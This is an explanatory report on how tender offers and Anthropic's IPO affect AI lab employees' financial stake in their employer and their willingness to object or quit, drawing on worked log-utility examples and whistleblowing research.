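# Do share sales before an IPO loosen AI employees' financial ties to their lab's growth?

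## How does an AI employee's wealth come to depend on the lab?

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI systems, pay their staff partly in salary and partly in company stock. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both grew for years as private companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. During those years, both held tender offers, in which a company lets its staff sell some of their shares at a set price to investors or back to the company. A tender offer gives staff liquidity, the ability to turn shares into cash, before the initial public offering (IPO), when a company first sells shares to the public and joins an exchange.

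The sales matter beyond personal finance because lab employees are among the few people who can see from the inside how carefully a lab handles the risks of its technology. An employee whose wealth depends on the lab's valuation (the total price investors put on the company) has a financial reason to favour growth and dislike whatever slows it, such as a delayed release or a strict law. People disagree about whether selling shares early weakens or strengthens that reason.

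### Pay in stock

When a lab hires someone, it promises them a grant of shares, or of rights to shares, which they earn in instalments over several years. This process is called vesting. Employees who leave lose their unvested stock but normally keep what has vested. Under a common four-year schedule at American start-ups, nothing vests until the first anniversary, when a quarter of the grant vests at once. The rest vests in small monthly or quarterly portions.

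Companies usually add new grants in later years, each with its own vesting schedule. After five years at a lab, an employee may have earned all of the first grant but only part of two or three others, so a valued employee can rarely leave without giving up unvested equity.

The stock comes in several forms. Aspiriant's *Planning for What Comes Next at Anthropic* (2026), a wealth adviser's guide for the company's staff, covers options, restricted stock units (RSUs) and shares employees have bought. An option is a right to buy a share at a price fixed when the option is granted, so it makes money only if the share price rises above that level. An RSU is a promise to deliver a share once certain conditions are met, and it keeps some value even if the share price falls. Tax treatment also differs between the forms, and Aspiriant warns that tax may be one of the largest costs when staff sell.

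Salaries at the labs are high, but employees' stock can be worth far more. In August 2026, Anthropic was advertising base pay of $320,000 to $405,000 for one senior grade of software engineer, according to *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $965 billion little more than a year later (Fortune, 2026), nearly a sixteenfold rise. Each share gained less than that because the company issued new shares to investors along the way, but a grant worth $400,000 at the start of the period would still have been worth several million dollars at the end.

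### Why staff cannot simply sell

Shareholders can sell listed shares through a broker in seconds, but they need the company's permission to sell private ones. In a public notice, OpenAI (2025) forbade any transfer of its equity without its written consent and declared unapproved transfers void. The ban covers pledges, so employees also need consent to use their shares as security for a loan. Anthropic (2026) had a similar rule while it was private. Any sale without its board's approval was void, and the company would not recognise the buyer as a stockholder.

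Neither lab was unusual in this. Most start-ups require board approval for transfers of common stock, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026), and many also keep a right of first refusal, which lets the company or its investors buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered. The company therefore controls lab employees' access to the "secondary market" for private stock, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) defines as investors obtaining shares from existing holders such as employees or early investors.

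As a result, an employee can be rich on paper but short of cash. Employees of private companies may owe tax on their stock before they can sell any of it, as Canadian HR Reporter's *AI liquidity* explains. Companies used to go public fairly early, which let employees sell their shares. Now companies can put off an IPO because they can raise large sums privately. Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it listed in 2012, The Philadelphia Inquirer notes, whereas OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion and has still not listed. Tender offers have become more important to tech workers as fewer companies go public, according to Fortune (2024).

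### How a tender offer works

Before employees sell shares in a tender offer, the lab sets the price, normally based on the value outside investors gave the company in its latest funding round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that the offer Anthropic was preparing in February 2026 put the company's value at $350 billion or more, the same figure it was discussing with investors in its fundraising. Employees can then sell at the set price or keep their shares, but they do not negotiate it.

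Reports of these valuations can look inconsistent because some include the new money raised in the round and others don't. OpenAI's March 2026 round valued the company at $730 billion before the investors' $122 billion and at $852 billion after it. Both figures correspond to the same price per share.

Next the lab needs a buyer, which can be outside investors or the lab itself. In October 2025 OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of stock to a group of outside investors that included Thrive Capital, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX of Abu Dhabi and T. Rowe Price, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from its current and former employees, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. Outside investors' money goes to the employees and leaves the lab's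 own funds unchanged, while a buyback uses cash that the lab could have spent on computing power or research.

The lab also decides who may sell and how much. For the October 2025 sale, OpenAI raised the cap from $10 million to $30 million a person and let staff sell only shares they had held for at least two years. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* reports these details, citing the Wall Street Journal. Fortune (2025) instead described the condition as two years of service at the company. More than 600 current and former employees sold shares, and about 75 of them reached the cap, together receiving about $2.25 billion, a third of the money.

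Eligible staff then choose how much to offer, up to their limit. OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion that October, but staff sold only about two-thirds of that amount (Sharecast News, 2025). The personal cap may explain some of the shortfall, and some employees may have held on to shares because they expected a better price later. The valuation did rise, from $500 billion at that sale to $852 billion at the next one ten months later.

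An employee's unsold shares still tie their wealth to the lab. Suppose an engineer joined a lab exactly three years ago with a grant of 8,000 shares and received another 2,000 a year ago, both vesting over four years. By now 6,500 shares have vested and 3,500 have not. If the lab allows employees to sell only stock they have held for two years, the engineer can sell just the 2,000 shares that vested on the first anniversary of joining. After that sale, the engineer's wealth still depends on the value of the other 8,000 shares.

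A capped share sale barely changes how much the largest holders' wealth depends on the lab. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in court that his shares were worth roughly $30 billion, according to The Decoder. The $30 million cap is about a thousandth of that.

### Three ties, and the one that a sale cuts

Three different things tie an employee's finances to a lab: the vested stock, the unvested stock and the chance to sell again.

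The value of an employee's vested stock rises and falls with the lab's valuation. Selling shares in a tender offer weakens this tie, because the cash keeps its value whatever happens to the company. A former employee who keeps vested shares still gains as much from the lab's growth as a current employee with the same holding, and loses as much if a new law or a scandal lowers the share price.

Unvested stock ties employees' wealth to their jobs, because they forfeit the stock if they resign or the lab dismisses them. A tender offer does not remove this tie, since staff cannot sell unvested stock. A sale at a high price can even make employees feel the tie more strongly, because it gives them a recent, credible estimate of how much they would lose by resigning.

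The chance to sell again is easier to overlook. Vested stock in a private company pays no bills until somebody may buy it, so its owner depends on the lab to hold another tender offer and to let the owner take part. OpenAI has, since 2024, let former employees join on equal terms with current ones. A sale leaves this dependence in place for every share still unsold, and a regular run of sales gives staff good reason to plan around the next. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, held one twice a year for two years while it was private, according to Mascarenhas, in *OpenAI Employees Have Cashed Out $3 Billion in Shares*. A stock-market listing dissolves most of this tie, because the owner can then sell to anyone once the lock-up is over. (A lock-up is a period after an IPO during which existing holders may not sell, or may sell only part of their stock.)

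### The sums, and where the labs stand

The technology news site The Information estimated in June 2026 that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out about $14 billion in private share sales over five years. Canadian HR Reporter, which relays the estimate, adds that OpenAI held at least eight of these sales and that more than $9 billion went to its employees. The remaining sum, less than $5 billion, would have gone to Anthropic's sellers and the early investors. Anthropic is younger and started later, with its first buyback in May 2025.

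Most of OpenAI's total is recent. Mascarenhas had earlier counted nearly $3 billion in sales by its staff since 2021. The October 2025 sale alone was more than twice as large, and Tech Brew's *The AI lottery is paying out early* called it probably the largest pre-IPO payout of its kind in tech history. The $7 billion buyback of August 2026 came after the June estimate and would raise the two labs' combined total to about $21 billion.

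By December 2026 the labs' employees were in different positions. Anthropic's stock began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, at an offer price of $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). There was no public market before then, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its tender offers have now ended, and its employees sell on the exchange, subject to a lock-up.

xAI, the lab behind the Grok models, is a subsidiary of SpaceX, which listed earlier in 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Fore reports that the listing made thousands of current and former SpaceX employees millionaires and left about 400 of them with stakes worth more than $100 million. These figures include welders and rocket engineers, so they are weak evidence about the wealth of xAI's researchers in particular.

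OpenAI is still private. In early November, investors paid in $11 billion of a new funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that the company had hoped for at least $1.4 trillion but lowered its target when investors showed less interest than it expected. With the listing now due in the first half of 2027, a tender offer remains the main way for OpenAI's employees to get cash out of their stock.

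### Two opposing claims

Supporters of the sales argue that cash makes staff freer to object, to resign or to support laws that their employer opposes. An employee whose whole fortune is stock they cannot sell has a strong financial reason to avoid a quarrel with the company that controls it. With a few million dollars in the bank, the same employee could pay for a lawyer and live for years without a salary. Less of their wealth would also depend on the company's valuation, so a pause in development or a costly regulation would hurt their finances less.

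The opposing view is that each sale makes employees more eager for the lab to scale up and more reluctant to do anything that would spoil the next sale. Staff are paid at the price of the latest funding round, which rises when the lab grows quickly. They usually keep most of their shares, now worth more than before, and another sale may be a year away. Paper wealth is easy to discount if it never turns into money, but after two or three sales the shares have paid for houses, and employees have learned from experience that they can make money by holding shares while the valuation rises.

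Labs hold tender offers largely to keep employees, which gives the second claim some support. Javier Avalos, who runs the market-data firm Caplight, told The Information that a company feels heavy pressure to provide liquidity once its employees have been fully vested for a while, and Canadian HR Reporter describes the sales as a way to retain scarce talent. If labs expected the cash to make researchers leave, they would hesitate to offer it. But an employee who stays longer because of a sale may also speak more freely, having less to fear from dismissal.

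A lab's safety culture is at stake in the dispute, meaning the habits and norms that determine whether staff raise risks and whether anyone listens and acts. Written policies are only part of this culture. Even if a lab has an excellent procedure for reporting a dangerous result, its staff may prefer not to use it in the month before a share sale.

Anthropic's leaders have worried about this openly enough to change how they hire. Fore, citing the news site Axios, reports that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero as a result. The answers are less informative than they might be, because candidates can guess what the company hopes to hear and do not yet own the stock. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had told the interviewer such a fall would not make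 them happy.

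## How much of the stake is left after an employee sells?

Supporters and critics of early share sales can both be right about the same employee because they measure the employee's stake differently. Dollar exposure is how many dollars the employee gains or loses when the lab's valuation changes. Portfolio share is the fraction of the employee's wealth held in the lab's stock. A sale immediately reduces both. If the valuation then rises, dollar exposure can soon exceed its level before the sale while portfolio share remains lower than it was.

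### A worked example

A hypothetical employee has $10 million of vested stock, $5 million of unvested stock and $0.5 million in other savings. Stock makes up $15 million of this $15.5 million portfolio, or 97%. If the lab's valuation halves, the employee loses $7.5 million.

The lab then holds a tender offer, and the employee sells $2 million of vested stock. After paying 40% of the proceeds in tax, the employee keeps $1.2 million in cash. The employee now has $13 million in lab stock and $1.7 million outside the lab, so lab stock makes up 88% of the portfolio.

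If the valuation doubles over the following year, the remaining stock will be worth $26 million and its share of the employee's portfolio will be back up to 94%. A 50% fall would then cost the employee $13 million, compared with $7.5 million before the sale.

| | Lab stock | Money elsewhere | Portfolio share | Cost of a 50% fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | $15m | $0.5m | 97% | $7.5m |
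| Just after the sale | $13m | $1.7m | 88% | $6.5m |
| After the sale and a doubling | $26m | $1.7m | 94% | $13m |
| After a doubling, with no sale | $30m | $0.5m | 98% | $15m |

Growth raised this employee's dollar exposure, and the sale made the increase slightly smaller. A colleague who started with the same holdings and sold nothing would lose $15 million in the same fall. Comparing the seller with that colleague shows whether a tender offer loosens the tie. A prediction of how staff will react to a proposed pause in development should instead use the size of their stake at the time, whatever made it grow.

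Dollar exposure recovers from a sale much faster than portfolio share does. In the example, a 15% rise in the valuation would bring the stock back to $15 million. For the portfolio share to return to 97%, the stock would have to reach $51 million, almost four times its value just after the sale.

OpenAI's valuation rose from $500 billion in October 2025 to $730 billion the following March, excluding the new money investors put in, so each share gained at most 46%. An employee would have had to sell almost a third of their combined vested and unvested stock in the October sale to have no more dollars at stake in March than before it.

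New grants also rebuild the stake. OpenAI's stock pay averages $1.5 million per employee (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). If the employee in the example received a grant of that size soon after the tender offer, it would replace three-quarters of the stock they had sold. The new stock would all be unvested, so the employee would lose it if they left the company, whereas they could have kept the shares they sold.

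The example counts stock at its full paper value but cash after tax, so the employee looks $0.8 million poorer after the sale. The employee will also owe tax on the remaining stock when they sell it, though. If we deduct 40% tax from all the stock, the employee's wealth is $9.5 million both before and after the sale. The stock's share of the portfolio falls from 95% to 82% with the sale, then rises to 90% when the stock doubles in value.

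### The diminishing value of money

An extra million dollars changes the life of someone with half a million far more than that of someone with $20 million. Economists describe this with a utility function, a formula that turns a person's wealth into a measure of how well off they are. A common choice is log utility, the natural logarithm of wealth. It treats equal percentage changes as equally important, so halving someone's wealth lowers their utility by 0.69, whether from $20 million to $10 million or from $2 million to $1 million.

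Under log utility, the harm from the lab's stock going to zero is the logarithm of wealth before the collapse divided by wealth after it:

- Before the sale, it is ln(15.5 / 0.5) = 3.43, the equivalent of losing half one's wealth five times in a row.
- Just after the sale, it is ln(14.7 / 1.7) = 2.16, or about three halvings.
- After the valuation doubles, it is ln(27.7 / 1.7) = 2.79, or about four halvings.
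- If the employee had sold nothing before the doubling, it would be ln(30.5 / 0.5) = 4.11, or nearly six.

After the doubling, a collapse would cost the employee $26 million instead of $15 million. It would still do less harm than a collapse before the sale, because the $1.2 million from the tender offer more than triples what the employee would have left.

The cash protects the employee much less against smaller falls in the valuation. The loss from a 50% fall is 0.66 before the sale, 0.58 just after it and 0.63 after the doubling. These figures are close because the employee still has at least $8 million after the fall in every case, and another million matters little at that level. For a 10% fall, the loss is 0.10 before the sale and 0.09 just after it.

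A modest sale has a limited effect on an employee's independence. A delayed release or a new reporting law would probably cut a lab's valuation by far less than half, and under log utility the seller should mind such a loss almost as much as before the sale. The sale does far more to reduce the employee's fear of the company failing.

These figures assume log utility, under which people never reach a point where they have enough money. But some employees may have a target, such as paying off a house or never needing to work again. For them, a sale that reaches the target could matter much more than the figures imply, and later gains much less.

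### Why theory favours selling

*Stock Options for Undiversified Executives* (2002), by the economists Brian Hall and Kevin Murphy, compares what a stock option costs a company with what it is worth to the executive who receives it. The cost is roughly what an outside investor would pay for the option. Such an investor owns small stakes in many companies, so a fall in one company's share price does little damage. An executive usually cannot sell the option or insure against a fall in the share price, and may already have much of their wealth in the same company.

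Hall and Murphy calculated the certainty equivalent of an executive's stock option, the amount of guaranteed cash that would leave the executive equally well off. It was well below what the option cost the company. The gap was larger for executives who disliked risk more or held more of their wealth in company stock. Executives often exercise options early for the same reason, giving up some of the options' market value to get money they can invest elsewhere.

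The same argument applies to the employee in the worked example. Suppose the employee has not yet sold any stock, and the lab's valuation is equally likely to double or halve. The $15 million of stock will become either $30 million or $7.5 million, an average of $18.75 million. Under log utility, the employee would be equally content with a guaranteed $15.1 million, about a fifth less than that average.

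If a share *f* of this employee's wealth is in the lab, their total wealth is multiplied by 1 + *f* if the valuation doubles and by 1 − *f*/2 if it halves. The average of the logarithms of these two factors is highest when *f* is one half. So if the employee could sell freely and paid no tax, they should move nearly half of their wealth out of the lab, even though they expect the stock to gain 25% on average.

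Under log utility, the share of wealth an employee should keep in the lab depends heavily on how optimistic they are. An employee who sees a 66% chance that the stock doubles and a 34% chance that it halves should keep 98% of their wealth in the lab. If they instead see a 5% chance that it becomes worthless and a 29% chance that it halves, with the chance of doubling unchanged, they should keep about 70%. Holding almost everything in the lab makes sense under this model only for someone who is hopeful about its growth and nearly certain it will survive.

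### What staff did when they could sell

At OpenAI's sale in October 2025, some employees sold as much as they could and others sold less. The figures for individual sellers come from the Wall Street Journal's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket of the AI boom*, which The Currency republished. Tech Brew calculated that sellers received about $11 million each on average. Without the 75 or so who reached the $30 million cap, the average is about $8 million.

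Some of the largest holders would probably have sold more if OpenAI had let them. The earlier cap of $10 million had frustrated top researchers and engineers who were eligible to sell more, according to the personal-finance site Moneywise. OpenAI raised the cap at investors' request, according to The Decoder's summary of the same Journal report. A few people who reached the cap put their remaining shares into charitable accounts.

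In total, though, employees left about $3.7 billion of the permitted sales unused. A person familiar with the deal suggested that this could show confidence in the company's long-term prospects, according to Ghaffary (2025), in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*. OpenAI staff took the same view, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly closes new $6.6B secondary sale at $500B valuation* (2025). People who own OpenAI stock have an interest in that interpretation, so their support for it is weak evidence.

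Anthropic's employees also sold less than they could have. Early in 2026 the company arranged a tender offer at a $350 billion valuation, and investors were reportedly ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock. Employees offered less than that, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on The Information. One possible reason, it says, is that some employees thought they would do better by selling after the IPO.

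Employees who waited to sell soon held more valuable shares. By mid-April investors had offered to put money into Anthropic at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026). That was more than double the valuation in the tender offer, but Anthropic had not accepted the offers, so staff could not yet sell at that price. By June the valuation had reached $965 billion, though the PitchBook analyst Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, asked what the company's prospectus would have to show to justify that figure.

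### Why staff kept their shares

Optimism fits the evidence from both labs. OpenAI's valuation had risen from $300 billion to $500 billion in the months before its October sale, and Anthropic's had grown more than fivefold in the year before its own. Employees who had seen this could easily believe that the next price would be higher. They also saw products and sales figures before outsiders did, so their optimism may have rested on good information as well as on past increases.

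The coming IPO is a good explanation for why Anthropic employees held on to shares, but a poor one for OpenAI, whose sale took place more than a year before it expected to list. Employees who expect a listing within months have less reason to sell now, because they will soon have another chance that doesn't depend on the company's permission. But the price could fall or the listing could be delayed, so employees who wait must also be at least somewhat optimistic.

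Tax gives some employees a reason to delay selling. Employees with incentive stock options, a common type in the United States, pay the lower long-term capital gains rate on their profit if they keep the shares for at least two years after receiving the option and one year after exercising it. If they sell sooner, they pay income-tax rates on some or all of the profit. Anthropic's staff held much of their stake as options, so these rules may have mattered to those who had exercised recently. Tax is a weaker reason to wait for people who have already met the holding periods, since they will owe it whether they sell now or later.

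Loyalty is the hardest motive for holding shares to separate from the others, because people who believe in a lab's plans also tend to expect its valuation to rise. Loyal employees and optimistic ones therefore behave alike while the price is going up. Anthropic's interviewers look for loyalty, and some employees may see selling as a sign of doubt in the company. Others hold stock to donate it later. But devotion to a lab's mission is not in itself a reason to own its shares, because an employee can sell everything and keep doing the same work.

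Optimism is therefore the most likely reason that employees at both labs kept shares, with the IPO a further reason at Anthropic. Employees who are waiting for a listing plan to loosen their financial tie to the lab soon, while those who expect years of growth have chosen to keep it. Neither lab has published its employees' reasons, and the totals don't show how many employees had each one.

### Anthropic's IPO

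Anthropic's listing put a public price on its employees' holdings. Two days before trading began, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated an offer price of $70 to $78 a share, but the company settled on $83. At that price, employees held about $232 billion, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*. That averages about $44 million for each of some 5,300 staff.

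The $232 billion seems to exclude the seven co-founders' shares. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the company's filings that employees had around 1.8 billion options with an average exercise price of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. At $83 a share, the options were worth about $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion, which add up to close to $232 billion without any founders' shares. The founders' stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion together. If the total had included them, they would have made up 60% of it.

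The lock-up terms support the same conclusion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that, under the draft prospectus, Anthropic's non-founder directors and officers, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 316 million shares on the first day of trading, a cap of 10% of the group's holdings. These terms imply that the group held about 3.2 billion shares, including those it could obtain through options and other awards. At $83 a share, these would be worth more than $250 billion, enough to account for the $232 billion without any founders' shares.

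The $44 million average is a poor guide to what a typical employee has. It divides the stock among current staff, but former employees may own some of it, and outstanding awards normally include unvested stock. Early hires also hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites estimates from Hill.com that up to 2,800 employees had more than $10 million and about 600 had more than $100 million. Fore, citing CNBC, says at least 400 had more than $100 million.

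If Hill.com's estimates are right, the median employee has a little over $10 million, roughly a quarter of the average. The roughly 2,500 employees with less than $10 million together own at most $25 billion, about a ninth of the total, while the top 600 own at least $60 billion. An early engineer with $100 million would therefore lose far more money than a recent hire with $3 million from the same fall in the share price, even if both have nearly all their wealth in Anthropic.

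The first two days of trading showed how large those swings can be. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at $97.17. They closed the next day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee with 500,000 shares, slightly fewer than the average, lost $11.6 million on paper between the opening trade and the second day's close.

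Anthropic's seven co-founders cashed out about 1.4% of the value of their stakes in the IPO itself. In August, the company was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering and was considering longer lock-ups than usual, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The November filing listed 23.6 million shares for sale by existing holders, worth $1.96 billion at the final price. This matches the nearly $2 billion that the co-founders received, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Listing Turns 5,300 Employees Into Paper Millionaires* (2026).

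Other staff could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, and a further 35% becomes eligible for sale after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. MarketWatch reports that this batch unlocks on the second full trading day after the results and totals 1.7 billion shares, including stock held by other investors. More shares unlock after later results until the lock-up ends. Listed companies also tend to stop staff from trading just before results, though employees with preset selling plans can often keep selling.

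Consider an employee whose only wealth is fully vested Anthropic stock and who sells as soon as the lock-up permits. At a constant share price and a 40% tax rate, selling the first 10% of the original holding leaves 94% of the employee's wealth in the stock. Selling another 35% of the original holding lowers that to 67%. Until the results come out, even an employee who sells as early as possible remains almost as dependent on the company's valuation as before the IPO.

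It is not yet clear how many employees want to sell that fast. Investors traded 857 million Anthropic shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch, but that total does not show how many came from employees. Sales after the 2026 results will better show whether the employees who kept their shares in the early 2026 tender offer were waiting for the IPO or wanted to stay invested.

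## Does a cash cushion make employees readier to object or quit?

Employees who sell some of their shares gain a cash cushion, money outside the company that they could live on if they lost their jobs. Supporters of share sales expect this to make staff more willing to raise problems or quit.

### The decision to object

Economists would treat the choice to speak up as a comparison of costs and benefits. Speaking up is worth something to an employee who has noticed a danger, because the company may fix it, and because staying silent would trouble their conscience. But the company may also retaliate. The employee objects when

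value of speaking > *p* [*u*(*W*) − *u*(*W* − *L*)]

Here *p* is the chance of retaliation, *W* is the employee's wealth, *L* is what retaliation would cost them, and *u* is their utility function. The right-hand side is the expected loss of utility from speaking up. An employee who is sure nobody will listen may put the left-hand side close to zero, in which case no amount of cash makes objecting worthwhile.

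Suppose an employee has $4 million, of which $3 million is unvested stock that they would forfeit if dismissed. Under log utility, dismissal would reduce their utility by ln(4/1) = 1.39. For a colleague with $10 million who would forfeit the same $3 million, the reduction would be ln(10/7) = 0.36, about a quarter as much. If each sees a 20% chance of being dismissed for raising a concern, their expected utility losses are 0.28 and 0.07. The richer colleague would therefore raise many concerns that the other would keep quiet about.

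Resigning is like objecting with *p* equal to 1, because an employee who resigns is certain to lose their unvested stock. The employee with $10 million needs about as strong a reason to resign as the employee with $4 million needs to make a complaint that carries a one-in-four risk of dismissal. Greater wealth should therefore affect resignations more than complaints.

A rising valuation does not bring this freedom by itself. Suppose the first employee's $4 million is all in lab stock and the share price rises to 2.5 times its earlier level. The employee now has $10 million, of which $7.5 million is unvested. Losing the unvested stock would still lower their log utility by 1.39, because the drop depends only on the fraction of wealth at risk. That fraction falls as stock vests and rises with each new grant.

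### What a sale at a fair price changes

Employees who sell stock at a fair price in a tender offer receive cash of equal value, so the sale changes neither *W* nor the unvested part of *L*. The comparison between $4 million and $10 million therefore overstates the effect of tender offers, because it describes two people with different fortunes rather than one person before and after a sale.

After tax, the employee from the earlier worked example has $9.5 million, including $0.5 million in savings. If dismissed, the employee would lose $3 million of that in unvested stock. Measured as a drop in log wealth, the loss is ln(9.5/6.5) = 0.38 both before and after the employee sells $2 million of shares.

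A sale makes the same wealth safer, so a price that is fair to an outside investor can be generous to a cautious employee, for the reasons Hall and Murphy (2003) give. If the lab's valuation is equally likely to double or halve, the sale is worth as much to this employee as a certain gain of about $225,000, a modest 2% of their wealth. Their fear of losing the unvested stock barely changes, falling from 0.374 to 0.369.

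Employees who are optimistic about the share price may not feel even that benefit. The economists Bergman and Jenter found that companies grant options widely when staff are likely to be too optimistic about the share price.

Employees can also spend cash, unlike private stock. Suppose a dispute with the lab would cost an employee $300,000 in living expenses and legal fees over a year, during which they could neither sell their shares nor borrow against them. If we count only cash as wealth and the employee starts with $500,000, the dispute would lower their log utility by ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If they had first sold shares for $1.2 million after tax, the loss would be ln(1.7/1.4) = 0.19.

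This second calculation overstates the effect, because unsold stock still has some value and the employee may find work well before the year ends. The true effect is somewhere between no change and a drop of four-fifths. It will be large for someone with a mortgage and two months' savings, and small for someone who already has years of expenses saved. For the same reason, an employee's first sale should increase their independence far more than their third.

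Cash from an earlier tender offer can also help employees keep their vested options when they leave. Start-ups often give departing staff only about three months to exercise their options before they lapse. Anthropic's options had an average exercise price of $2.91 a share at its listing, so exercising 200,000 of them would cost $582,000 before any tax. An employee without that money could lose options they had already earned, which adds to *L* and gives them a strong reason to stay.

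So a sale at a fair price can change the decision of an employee who is afraid of running out of cash, but it does little for someone whose main worry is losing unvested stock.

### Fear of losing the job

Retaliation is common enough that employees are right to worry about it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed it. Employees exposed 17% of the 152 cases that were brought to light by someone other than the company's board or managers, more than auditors or the stock-market regulator did.

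In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the whistleblower reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers hid their identity. These people presumably spoke up because they thought it was worth the risk, so those who stayed silent may have expected even worse.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested whether fear of losing a job keeps people quiet by studying large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make job loss hurt less. When benefits rose, workers filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, which suggests that the extra complaints had substance. The effect appeared mainly in companies where retaliation was more likely, judging by their poor employee relations and weak internal controls. The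 formula predicts the same pattern, because a smaller *L* makes the most difference where *p* is high.

According to a seminar abstract for *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by an estimated 36.9%. Unemployment benefits replace only part of a wage for a limited time, so this estimate extrapolates well beyond the changes workers actually experienced, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

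Dahl and Knepper (2022), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, studied a cut in benefits instead. North Carolina halved the maximum total unemployment benefits a person could collect, from about $14,000 to $7,000. Unreported harassment can't be counted, so Dahl and Knepper measured the share of formal charges that had merit. If victims became more afraid to report, they should drop their milder or less clear-cut cases first, which would raise that share. After the cut, it rose by 7 percentage points relative to other states, an increase of more than 30%.

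The inference assumes that harassment stayed about as severe as before. But Dahl and Knepper found a similar pattern in another setting. Between 2000 and 2016, charges were more likely to have merit when unemployment in the victim's state and industry was high. In the recession after 2008, Americans searched Google for "sexual harassment in the workplace" much more often, but the number of formal charges barely changed.

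These studies are the best evidence that a cushion makes employees readier to object or quit, because neither the workers nor their employers chose the change in benefits. But unemployment benefits are extra money paid only to people who lose their jobs, so they reduce *L* directly, while a tender offer turns shares that employees already own into cash. The only similarity is that both give a dismissed worker something to live on. The sums also differ greatly, since $7,000 is about a week's base pay for the senior engineers Anthropic was hiring in August 2026.

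Laws against retaliation affect *p* instead. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that workplace injuries fell substantially in American states that banned companies from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Dahl and Knepper, citing an earlier version of the paper, put the fall in serious injuries at 12%. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the employee protections in the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 affected who exposed fraud, but they had only 27 cases of employee whistleblowing, too few to detect a modest improvement.

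Employees also hold back when they doubt anyone will act on their reports. In *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, Heese and Leonelli (2025) list uncertainty about regulators' willingness to investigate alongside fear of retaliation, and note that regulators increasingly issue press releases to address such problems. Press releases don't improve employees' finances, but they could raise the left-hand side of the formula by showing workers that the regulator takes tips seriously.

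### Stock as a reason for silence

Besides risking retaliation, an employee who owns stock may lose money by complaining, because the complaint itself may lower the share price. Dyck and colleagues measured an average fall of about 20% in the two days around the news that exposed a fraud. The employee in the worked example would lose $3 million if such a fall came before they sold any shares, and $2.6 million if it came just after the sale. A modest sale therefore only slightly weakens this reason to keep quiet.

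In theory, stock could also make employees more willing to report fraud, because fraud usually does more damage the longer it lasts and long-term shareholders should want it stopped early. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* presents both this argument and the opposite one, that stock rewards people for protecting today's price. When Dyck and colleagues counted employees with large option holdings among the people who have a financial reason to expose fraud, their results did not change, which gives no support to the idea that owning stock makes employees more likely to expose it.

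The main evidence that stock silences people comes from Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*. They examined 784 shareholder lawsuits over alleged false accounting at 663 American companies between 1996 and 2011, and compared the options these companies gave to ordinary employees with the grants at companies that faced no such allegation. Posner (2016) reports the main figures, as percentages of all the company's shares:

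| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Not accused | 1.62% |
| Accused, and an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Accused, and no employee did | 2.44% |

During the alleged misreporting, companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more stock options than companies with one. Their employees also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the company's shares, compared with 3.47% at companies with a whistleblower. Rajgopal said even small increases in stock-based incentives were enough to make employees less likely to report wrongdoing, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016).

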